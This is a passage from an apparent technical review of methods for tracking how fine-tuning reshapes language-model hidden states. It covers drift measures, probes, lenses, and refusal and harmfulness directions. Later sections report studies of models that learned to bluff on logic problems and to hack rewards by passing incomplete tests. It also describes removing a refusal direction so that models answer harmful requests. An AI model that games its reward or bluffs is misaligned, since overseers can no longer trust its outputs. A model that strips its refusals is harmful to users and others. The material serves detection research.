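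In their layer-wise study of SFT, Zhao and colleagues use all four measures, along with weight changes and two kinds of intervention. They compare the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on text from seven datasets, including general knowledge questions, school mathematics, code and encyclopaedia articles.

In the 32B model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to roughly 0.94 at the last layer. Mean shift was below 1 for most of the network and rose to more than 12 over the final five layers, but these figures seem to come from a model with 40 layers, so they may not describe the 32B model. SFT would produce a large mean shift with only a modest fall in CKA if it mostly pushed the late states in a common direction and kept much of their arrangement. However, states tend to be larger in the last layers, and Zhao and colleagues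 give the shift in raw units, so some of the rise may come from the larger states.

Their CKA formula is uncorrected, so given the inflation described above, a score of 0.98 is weak evidence that the lower layers stayed the same. The drop in the later layers is more informative, since every layer has the same number of texts and dimensions. A shuffled baseline for each layer would still help, because the inflation also depends on how widely the states spread, which changes with depth.

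Effective rank followed a rather different pattern. In both the base and SFT models, it rose after the first layer, stayed steady through the middle of the network and collapsed over roughly the last fifth, and the two curves nearly coincided. For OLMo2-13B it fell from about 0.05 to below 0.01. These must be rescaled values, as the formula can't give less than 1. The late collapse was therefore present after pre-training, but a researcher who looked only at the SFT model could easily have mistaken it for an effect of SFT.

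How much the upper layers change depends on the task and the training set-up. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to translate different languages. On the source side, CKA between them was often above 0.95 even at layer 36, while on the target side it fell below 0.20 in some cases. In *SliceFine* (2025), fine-tuning for paraphrase detection left the upper layers close to the original. Fine-tuning to judge sentiment or grammar moved them further, and the shift grew with the rank of the update. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.94 is therefore specific to their models and training data.

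#### Weight changes

Unlike changes in the hidden states, weight changes don't accumulate from layer to layer, so they show more directly where training acted. Zhao and colleagues measured them in a separate fine-tuning run, adding up the squared changes in each layer's four attention matrices and taking the square root:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \|W_{\text{SFT}} - W_{\text{base}}\|_F^2}.$$

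In OLMo2-13B, the result rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. This suggests that training changes the upper layers more, though the increase is much less steep than the spike in mean shift. The sum leaves out the MLP weights, which make up a large part of each layer.

They also report a correlation of −0.79 between a layer's weight change and its cosine similarity to the base model. This correlation doesn't show that the weight changes cause the changes in the states. Weight change rises with depth and cosine similarity falls with it, and any two quantities that rise or fall with depth will correlate across 40 layers, even if neither causes the other.

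#### Reading the next token from each layer

Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's states. In the 32B model, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers. It then rose above 0.60 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. They interpret the rise as the point where adaptation to the task emerges.

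I would be wary of that reading.

The output stage, which turns states into token scores, was trained on the last layer's states. An earlier layer may already encode the answer in a form that this stage cannot decode. This is a known problem with the logit lens, which the next section covers. So the sharp late rise may reflect the readout more than any change made by SFT.

#### Swapping layers

To test which layers matter, Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the base model with the same blocks from the SFT model, and vice versa. In one OLMo2-13B comparison on MMLU, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They describe this pattern as an inverted U and say it recurs across models and datasets.

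The largest of these effects amounts to three questions in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are marginal and suggest that the base and SFT models are too alike to produce larger ones. The choice of test probably contributes too, because MMLU mostly measures knowledge from pre-training, and the two models may differ little in that. A better test would measure something only the SFT model does, such as following a formatting instruction.

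#### Training only some of the layers

The study's clearest result comes from a training experiment in which Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal blocks and applied LoRA to some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. The OLMo2-7B scores given earlier are part of the results of this experiment and are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Best choice of layers | Score | Score with all layers |
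|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | second fifth | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo2-13B | middle three fifths | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | second and third fifths | 32% | 29% |

The paper calls the winning block in the 7B model "upper-middle", but the block's code is 01000. The first digit in these codes stands for the block nearest the input, so 01000 means the second fifth of the layers from the input, or roughly layers 7 to 12 of 32.

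Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers worked badly. The bottom fifth gave 22% on the 13B model and 25% on the 32B model. On the 1B model, the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. In a finer test on OLMo2-13B, using a dataset for detecting toxic text, accuracy rose from 45.0% for training the first tenth of the layers to 47.7% for the fifth tenth, then fell to 38.2% for the last.

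So the layers that move most during ordinary fine-tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train. One plausible reason is that every later layer can use a change in the middle of the network, whereas a change in the last few layers can do little more than adjust how the model expresses what it has already computed.

The size of the advantage is less certain. If the scores come from all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The 9.5-point gain in the 7B model is well beyond that, but the 3-point gains in the larger models are not. The best block also differs from model to model, and picking it after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its lead. A fair test would choose the block using one set of problems and report its score on another.

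### Tracking the shape of the states

Malhotra and colleagues studied early fine-tuning using persistent homology. This method joins any two points in a cloud that are closer than some distance, then slowly increases that distance. At first every point is separate. Then points join into clusters, and the clusters merge until only one is left. Sometimes the joined points form a loop around an empty space, which closes once the distance is large enough to bridge the gap.

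For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop around the empty middle when points at a distance of 1 are connected. At a distance of about 1.41, the diagonals connect and fill in the loop. The method records the distances at which clusters merge and loops form and fill in. This record, called a barcode, depends only on the distances between points. Like CKA, it stays the same if the whole cloud rotates or shifts, but unlike CKA, it changes if the cloud doubles in size.

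Malhotra and colleagues took the last-token states of 250 prompts of one kind, such as harmful requests, and treated them as a cloud of points for each layer and checkpoint. They measured the speed of change as the distance between the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints, which is roughly the least adjustment needed to turn one barcode into the other. They did this for four models and three kinds of training data (helpful, harmless and mixed), giving 12 combinations.

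To test whether the change came early, they calculated how much of it occurred in the first third of the run and compared this with the same checkpoints in random order. Change was significantly concentrated at the start in 11 of the 12 combinations, all except Gemma-3-1B trained on helpful data. Three of the models showed the same rise and fall when they repeated the runs with different random seeds. The early change could still come from the optimiser, since a learning rate that starts high and then decays would produce the same pattern. Dividing the change in the states by the change in the weights would help to test this.

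Mean shift, total variance and the average distance between points all showed the burst, so persistent homology wasn't needed to detect it. In Gemma, mean shift and variance had returned to their usual level by about step 35, while the loop measure stayed high for longer. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign of continuing reorganisation that simpler measures miss. They may be right, but a random cloud of points of the same size and dimension contains about 238 loops, so many of the loops they tracked could be accidental, and the difference in duration may mean little. For a first look at a training run, mean shift is easier to compute and interpret than persistent homology.

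The three kinds of training data moved the barcode summaries in similar directions and differed mostly in how far they moved them. Harmless data generally moved them furthest.

The starting model seemed to matter more. Malhotra and colleagues calculated an entropy that is higher when clusters merge at more similar distances. During training, this entropy fell in the three base models but rose in Phi-3-mini, the only model that had already been instruction-tuned. Phi-3-mini also differed in its refusal rate, which reached between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data, while the base models' rate hardly changed. These rates come from a subset of 60 prompts, so the base models' 2–3% is only one or two refusals.

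Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the starting state influences the direction of change more than model size does. But Phi-3 was their only instruction-tuned model, so they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effects of Phi-3's other features, such as its pre-training data. Running the same training on the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B would be a more direct test.

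## Reading a behaviour from each layer

Drift shows how far a layer's states have moved, but not whether the movement is related to a particular behaviour. To look for a behaviour such as flattery, a researcher collects examples with and without it, records the model's hidden states for them at one layer, and finds a direction that separates the two groups. Repeating this at every layer and checkpoint gives a map of how readable the behaviour is.

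### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest direction runs from the average state of one group to the average state of the other:

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in +} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in -} h^{(l)}(x).$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. To score a new example, subtract the average training state from its hidden state and take the dot product with $d^{(l)}$ scaled to length 1. A high score means the state lies towards the positive group.

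A linear probe learns its direction from the labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example is positive as

$$P(+) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe's score is $w\cdot h+b$, and its normal cutoff is 0.

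The two directions can differ a lot, because the difference of means ignores how much the states vary within each group. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 2 along one coordinate and by 1 along another, and the standard deviation within each group is 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. The difference of means points mostly along the first coordinate. If the states are normally distributed, its AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) is about 0.67. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and reaches 0.998.

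A probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit its training labels in many ways, and the result depends on the details of the fitting, so it makes sense to compute both directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) computed both at all 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. Each direction, at its best layer, separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00.

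### Choosing and reporting a layer

With 28 layers to choose from, one will look best partly by luck. A careful researcher therefore splits the examples into three parts, fits the directions on the first, chooses the layer on the second and reports the score on the third. All versions of a problem need to stay in the same part, or the probe can be tested on problems that were already used to fit it.

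The best layer is often nearly tied with its neighbours. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) chose layers by their accuracy on 240 held-out logic problems. For one of their models, layer 29 had the highest accuracy, at 90.4%. When they repeated the procedure for a copy of the model on a second computing cluster, layer 28 had the highest, at 90.8%, a difference of one problem.

Researchers usually summarise a column of the map with the onset layer, the first to pass a chosen threshold, and the peak layer, the one with the highest score. These invented AUROC values continue the flattery example:

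| Layer | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.80, no layer passes at step 0, and the onset layer is 12 at steps 200 and 800. Since the table skips layers 7 to 11, the true onset could be any layer from 7 to 12. The peak is at layer 18, although layer 24 drifted furthest.

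The threshold should be higher than the accuracy a classifier could reach from the words alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* defines the onset layer as the first where accuracy reaches 0.60. One of its datasets pairs sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and a classifier using only the vocabulary scored 0.86 on it. Reaching 0.60 on such a dataset is little evidence of what the layer computes.

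### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A behaviour that shows in the next word, such as a refusal that starts with "I'm sorry", can be read without labelled examples. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a state from an earlier layer and passes it straight to the model's output stage:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\right).$$

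Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a state into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These are roughly the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

The logit lens fails when an earlier layer encodes information along different axes from those the output stage uses. For example, a model might have two-dimensional states and a vocabulary of "yes" and "no". Its output stage uses the first coordinate as the score for "yes" and the negative of that coordinate as the score for "no". At layer 5, the state is (0, 2) when the answer is yes and (0, −2) when it is no, and a later layer moves this value into the first coordinate. Without the rescaling step, the logit lens at layer 5 gives both words a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. A linear probe would read the answer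 perfectly from the second coordinate.

The tuned lens, from work by Belrose and colleagues (2023), corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + c_l)\right).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $c_l$ to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example, the translation would turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), which gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of −2, so "yes" gets a probability of 98%.

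Training separate tuned lenses for the base and SFT versions of OLMo2-32B would help show whether fine-tuning caused the late rise in next-token accuracy that Zhao and colleagues reported.

A tuned lens learns to match the model's output. If the model encodes the correct answer but outputs a wrong one, the lens will tend towards the wrong answer, so finding the correct one requires a probe trained on correct labels. A linear probe can still miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. For example, if positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates them, but the product of the two coordinates does, because it is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones.

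### When every layer scores near 100%

Probe accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on easy datasets it gets close early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* found that in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, average accuracy on sentences such as the "betrayed" and "greeted" pair reached about 95% after 4,000 steps of pre-training. It then stayed flat for the remaining 32,000 steps of the study. A probe can reach 100% accuracy whether the two groups' average scores are ±1 or ±5, so accuracy would not show a fivefold change in the gap between those averages.

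The paper's proposed remedy is to add random noise to the states and record the smallest amount, called the critical noise, that brings the probe's accuracy below 60%. States that are far apart, or that carry the same information in several directions, should tolerate more noise.

In a small experiment, the paper used LoRA to fine-tune an early checkpoint on fairy tales and fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. The probe's best accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three cases, but the average critical noise was 7.38 for the tales, 5.63 for the statements and 6.94 for Darwin.

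But critical noise depends on the size of the states. A fixed amount of noise disturbs small states more, and in this model the states grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. The paper's correction for size removed most of the difference between layers, as well as the apparent change after accuracy had levelled off in pre-training. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model trained on repeated statements remained the most fragile, but the 95% interval for its difference from the fairy-tale model ran from 0.01 to 0.91. There is therefore fairly weak evidence that critical noise detects changes that accuracy misses, and a harder test set may be more useful.

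### Frozen and refitted probes

A refitted probe is trained again at each checkpoint, so a high score means a linear classifier can still extract the information from that layer. A frozen probe keeps the weights and cutoff from one checkpoint, usually the starting model, so its score also depends on whether the information is still encoded the same way.

Suppose a frozen probe scores every positive example +5 and every negative example −5, with a cutoff of 0. Training then adds the same vector to every state, which raises every score by 8. Positive examples now score +13 and negative ones +3. All of them are above the cutoff, so if the two groups are the same size, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Every positive example still scores above every negative one, so the AUROC remains 1.

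Other changes leave a different pattern:

| Change since the probe was fitted | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All scores rise by 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The groups separate along a perpendicular direction instead | about 50% | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The groups merge | about 50% | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

If a study reports only the frozen probe's accuracy, the last three rows look the same. When only the cutoff is wrong, a few labelled examples from the new checkpoint are enough to reset it.

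### A model that learned to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov found a result close to the table's second row in a model that learned to bluff through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on logic problems, each with facts, rules and a goal. The model should answer "derivable" and give a proof if the goal follows from the facts and rules, and otherwise answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow.

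By design, the model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. On an underivable problem, it could always get this reward by bluffing, while an honest answer was rewarded only if its list passed an automatic check. (In control runs, honest answers were rewarded at random.) When bluffing earned more reward on average, the model often stopped giving honest answers. In ten such runs from the same starting model, it answered "underivable" on at most 1% of the underivable problems.

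Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the last prompt token at layer 27, where it was 99% accurate. A positive score meant "derivable". They then applied the frozen probe to the trained models. In the runs that stayed honest or became honest again, underivable problems scored between −18 and −9 on average. In the ten collapsed runs, underivable problems scored between +2 and +13 on average, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable problems.

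With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable, and its accuracy fell to 51–73%. But its AUROC was still 0.92–0.99, and a probe refitted at the end of each run was at least 97.5% accurate. Any cutoff between +13 and +22 would have fallen between the two groups' averages in every collapsed run.

The actual change was less uniform than adding 8 to every score. Bottman and Oblomkov describe it as a shift in the scores of the underivable problems, and an AUROC as low as 0.92 suggests that the two groups overlapped more than before. The overlap was smaller at layer 25, where the same kind of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

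Surface clues probably don't explain these scores, because each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with a single item in one rule replaced. The two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length.

It is harder to say what the probe detects. The starting model was almost always right, so whether a problem was derivable nearly always matched the answer the model was about to give, and the probe could have learned either. After the collapse, the model answered "derivable" for both groups, but the probe's ranking still followed whether the problems were actually derivable. That ranking could reflect how strongly the model leaned towards "derivable", if it leaned less strongly on the underivable problems. Even so, the model would still be distinguishing the two kinds of problem internally.

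Bottman and Oblomkov also ran the test on problems that needed proofs three levels deep, where the starting probe was only 90% accurate. The AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.895 to 0.953. These results come from one 3-billion-parameter model and one artificial task, and bluffing in ordinary conversation might look different inside the model.

### Which directions survive post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their SFT and finished versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. It examines where the models process facts, their directions for truthfulness and refusal, and their confidence.

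#### Facts

To locate facts, Du and colleagues paired statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the false statement through the model, but replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the true one. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that layer and token carried information relevant to the fact. They repeated this at every layer and token to map where each model carried such information.

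The maps for the base Llama model and its post-trained versions were very similar, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set everything in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes agreement easier to reach. Individual cells still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so "nearly identical locations" describes the overall pattern but not every cell.

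Du and colleagues also copied states between the base and post-trained models. Copying from the base model to the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

#### Truthfulness

For truthfulness, they computed a difference-of-means direction from true and false statements at layer 12 of the Llama models. They fitted it on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, so it could not rely on one topic or sentence pattern. The table shows how accurately the Instruct and base models' directions each classified the Instruct model's states.

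| Test statements | Instruct direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base direction did about as well as the model's own, and better on three of the six. Du and colleagues also used it for steering, adding or subtracting it to flip the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". It achieved 66–90% of the largest possible change in probability, compared with 62–88% for the model's own direction. Results for Mistral were similar, though they left out its SFT version because it classified these statements no better than chance.

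#### Refusal

Du and colleagues derived refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective direction for each model. They tested whether adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and whether removing each state's component along it made the model answer harmful ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

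| Model | Direction from | Refusals of harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no direction used | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | no direction used | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no direction used | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
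| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, whose own direction controlled refusal almost completely. The base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and report the same result for Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

The SFT rows are less clear. Adding the base direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, which is a substantial transfer. Removing it had no effect, but even removing the SFT model's own direction lowered refusals only to 79%.

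The base model's direction may also have been a poor estimate. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this by just four percentage points. The transfer could have failed because the base model hardly had a refusal mechanism to find, rather than because training had moved an existing one. A low cosine between the directions would also be expected if the most effective direction came from different layers in different models.

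Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, neurons in the last layer that adjust how confident a model's predictions are without changing their order. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so they do not explain why the models differ in confidence.

### How much a changed direction matters

A refitted probe can still detect a behaviour after post-training has greatly changed the direction that represents it. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on school mathematics. Directions fitted separately in each model had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, or an angle of roughly 63 degrees. In each model, a refitted probe separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00.

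How well the old direction still separates the groups depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the states spread equally in all directions, and the cosine between the old direction and the new difference of means is 0.45. The gap between the groups along the old direction is then 45% of the gap along the new one. If the gap along the new direction is 10 standard deviations, the old direction still has an AUROC above 0.999. If it is 2, the old direction's AUROC is only 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the new direction. A report that gives the cosine between two directions should therefore also give the old direction's AUROC at the new checkpoint.

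There are other reasons to be cautious about Nabi's results. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.99, so the probe could add little evidence. Nabi also did not train the GRPO model, and the two models may differ by more than GRPO. Their last-layer states had an average cosine similarity of only 0.489 (a drift, or one minus similarity, of 0.511), while similarity in the SFT study stayed above 0.96 throughout.

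### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report on LessWrong, tracked directions for harmful requests across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Only three are post-training checkpoints (SFT, DPO and Instruct), and the others run from the untrained model to the finished base model. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, using up to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts per category. They used layer 15 throughout because general harmfulness was easiest to read there in the Instruct model.

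The directions had an AUROC near 1 even in the untrained model, whose weights were random. That model cannot have learned what harm is, but the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different vocabulary, and even random weights produce different states for different words. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores for some categories to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy stayed near 1. The untrained model scored near chance only when each harmless prompt was a harmful one with its harmful content replaced and its sentence structure kept.

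The directions changed most between the base model and the SFT model, then stayed similar through DPO and the final model. All seven categories changed together, which Maruyama and Pace take as a sign of a general reorganisation of the states. A matching SFT run without safety data would test this.

Although the direction turned at SFT, directions from about step 80,000 of pre-training onwards still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the post-trained models. The post-trained models' directions also worked on checkpoints back to about the same step. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pre-training but less well on the post-trained models. These tests used the original prompts, so vocabulary probably helped separate the two groups.

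The early directions worked less well for steering. When added to the Instruct model, directions from the earliest checkpoints either made its output incoherent or, when rescaled, failed to control refusals reliably. Directions from later in pre-training had modest effects, and those from post-training checkpoints had much stronger effects. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that post-training changes the directions that govern refusal, although harmfulness and refusal are different properties.

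Maruyama and Pace also repeated the procedure 20 times with random labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs on later checkpoints were far above or below 0.5. A single run with random labels is therefore not enough to establish a baseline.

### Movement along a trait direction

A concept direction can also turn drift into a more specific measurement. Write $\bar{h}_t$ for the average state of checkpoint $t$ on a fixed set of prompts, and $\hat{v}$ for a direction of length 1 found in the starting model. The movement along that direction is

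$$(\bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_0)\cdot\hat{v}.$$

If the average state moves 3 units at a cosine of 0.6 to a flattery direction, it moves 1.8 units towards flattery. At a cosine of −0.6, it would move 1.8 units away.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this measurement on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by instructing each model to show or avoid the trait, then taking the difference between the average states over its responses. They fine-tuned the models on various datasets, some designed to teach a trait and others containing flawed answers in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. They then compared each fine-tuned model's movement along a trait direction, measured at the last prompt token, with another language model's rating of how strongly the fine-tuned model's answers showed the trait.

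Movement along the direction for a trait correlated with that trait at between 0.76 and 0.97, and with the other traits at between 0.34 and 0.86. Some of the correlation therefore comes from training that makes several traits worse at once, or simply moves the states further. Researchers have since used a similar method to track directions for reward hacking during training.

### What a probe cannot show

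A probe can detect information in a layer just as easily when no later layer uses it, so none of these readings shows that the model uses that information. The earliest OLMo 3 directions, for example, separated the prompts almost perfectly but did not control refusals.

The bluffing model's states, too, still distinguish derivable problems from underivable ones, but the model might base its answer on something else. A researcher could test this by moving the states of underivable problems back below the probe's original cutoff and checking whether the model starts answering "underivable" again.

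## Dating when a behaviour appears: reward hacking during reinforcement learning

The model that learned to bluff in the previous section was doing a simple form of reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In programming, a model hacks its reward when its code passes the tests without solving the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which the share of answers that the automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during GRPO training, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes appeared in all five runs, each with a different random seed.

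A developer who watched only the reward would think this training was going well. A warning sign inside the model would be useful if it appeared before the hacking became common. To find out whether it does, researchers have to determine when in training the internal change and the hacking each appear.

### When hacking starts

Hacking usually begins in a few answers and spreads, so its start date depends on a threshold. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using another language model as the judge, and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They tracked two quantities at each step $t$: the average bonus, $G(t)$, and the percentage of high-scoring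 answers with the feature, $M(t)$. After smoothing both, they defined the onset as

$$\min\{t : G(t) \ge g \text{ and } M(t) \ge m\}.$$

Across 12 pairs of thresholds $g$ and $m$, the gap between the earliest and latest onset within each run ranged from 4 to 142 steps in the six runs where hacking appeared. In the run with the widest gap, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

The type of hack mattered even more. On the same instruction-following data, the model began to exploit the bonus for particular words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues link this difference to the first 60 steps, when those words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Learning to answer well would therefore have discouraged self-praise at first.

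Hacking may also never start. It did not appear in two of Wang and colleagues' eight runs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning failed to produce it on another dataset, mainly in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A run that ends without hacking shows only that any onset would have come after the run ended.

### A layer-by-checkpoint map of reward hacking

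*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME; Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems with GRPO. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. A complete set, not used in training, measured whether the program worked. PRIME counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and below 0.1 on the complete one.

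The score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, and the hack rate approached 65%.

Beigi and colleagues proposed that the model acquires three abilities before hacking becomes common: assessing whether a program solves the task (correctness assessment), predicting whether the tests will accept it (proxy recognition), and identifying how a program could pass without solving the task (exploit reasoning). To measure these abilities, they collected a fixed set of tasks, each paired with a candidate program. The programs included full solutions, partial solutions, hacks and failed attempts. At every checkpoint, they asked the model one question per ability about each pair. Two other language models rated its written answers from 0 to 5.

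The map uses the hidden states from these prompts, taken at the last prompt token. For each ability $k$ and layer $l$, Beigi and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 200 to fit a difference-of-means direction, $v_{k,l}$, from prompts whose answers scored at most 1 to prompts whose answers scored at least 4. They then froze these directions, much as one freezes a probe, and computed a score for every layer and checkpoint:

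$$S_k(t,l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_{k,l}\cdot h_t^{(l)}(x_i)}{\|v_{k,l}\|}.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ fixed prompts, and each score fills one cell of the map for that ability. Beigi and colleagues report these onsets:

| Ability | Layer | Onset in hidden states | Onset in written answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | about 22 | step 22 | step 27 | 5 steps |
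| Proxy recognition | about 28 | step 43 | step 47 | 4 steps |
| Exploit reasoning | about 34 | step 96 | step 103 | 7 steps |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164. The three layers are about 46%, 58% and 71% of the way through the 48-layer model, so the later abilities also appear higher in the network.

On held-out examples, the directions predicted whether an answer would score at least 4, with an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. When whole types of hack were held out, the AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.86. Directions fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance.

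These scores measure how well the hidden state predicts the rating of the model's answer, not whether the answer is right. In correctness assessment, a clear, well-argued verdict can be rated highly even if it is wrong. At step 40, after this ability had supposedly appeared, the model still treated 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program did not solve the task.

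Beigi and colleagues also removed each state's component along the three directions, at one chosen layer per direction. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels. Coding accuracy without the flawed tests fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model wrote fewer partly working programs and more that simply failed, so they do not present the removal as a clean fix. The result is evidence that the directions help cause hacking in a trained model, but it can't show that the rise in exploit reasoning at step 96 led to the hacking at step 164.

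### The forecast comes from written answers

Beigi and colleagues also forecast hacking, but from the model's written answers rather than its hidden states. Their forecasting score is the share of hacks in the fixed set for which the model's answers score at least 4 on all three abilities. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

They then tested whether this score helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low, 18% if it was in the middle range and 37% if it was high. The answers therefore contained information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. They report no equivalent test for the hidden states, so the fact that the hidden states came first by a few steps does not show that they predict hacking better.

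At step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copy with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the forecasting score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In a separate branch with random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps.

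A developer who fixed the tests and saw hacking stop might therefore conclude too much. Still, the lasting score isn't very surprising, because a good code reviewer can explain how a program might pass weak tests without being correct, and rewarding correct programs doesn't push the model to lose that skill. A higher score also doesn't always mean more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with a score of 0.82 and a hack rate of 48%, while the 14B Qwen model ended with a score of 0.78 and a hack rate of 65%.

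### Problems with the early dates

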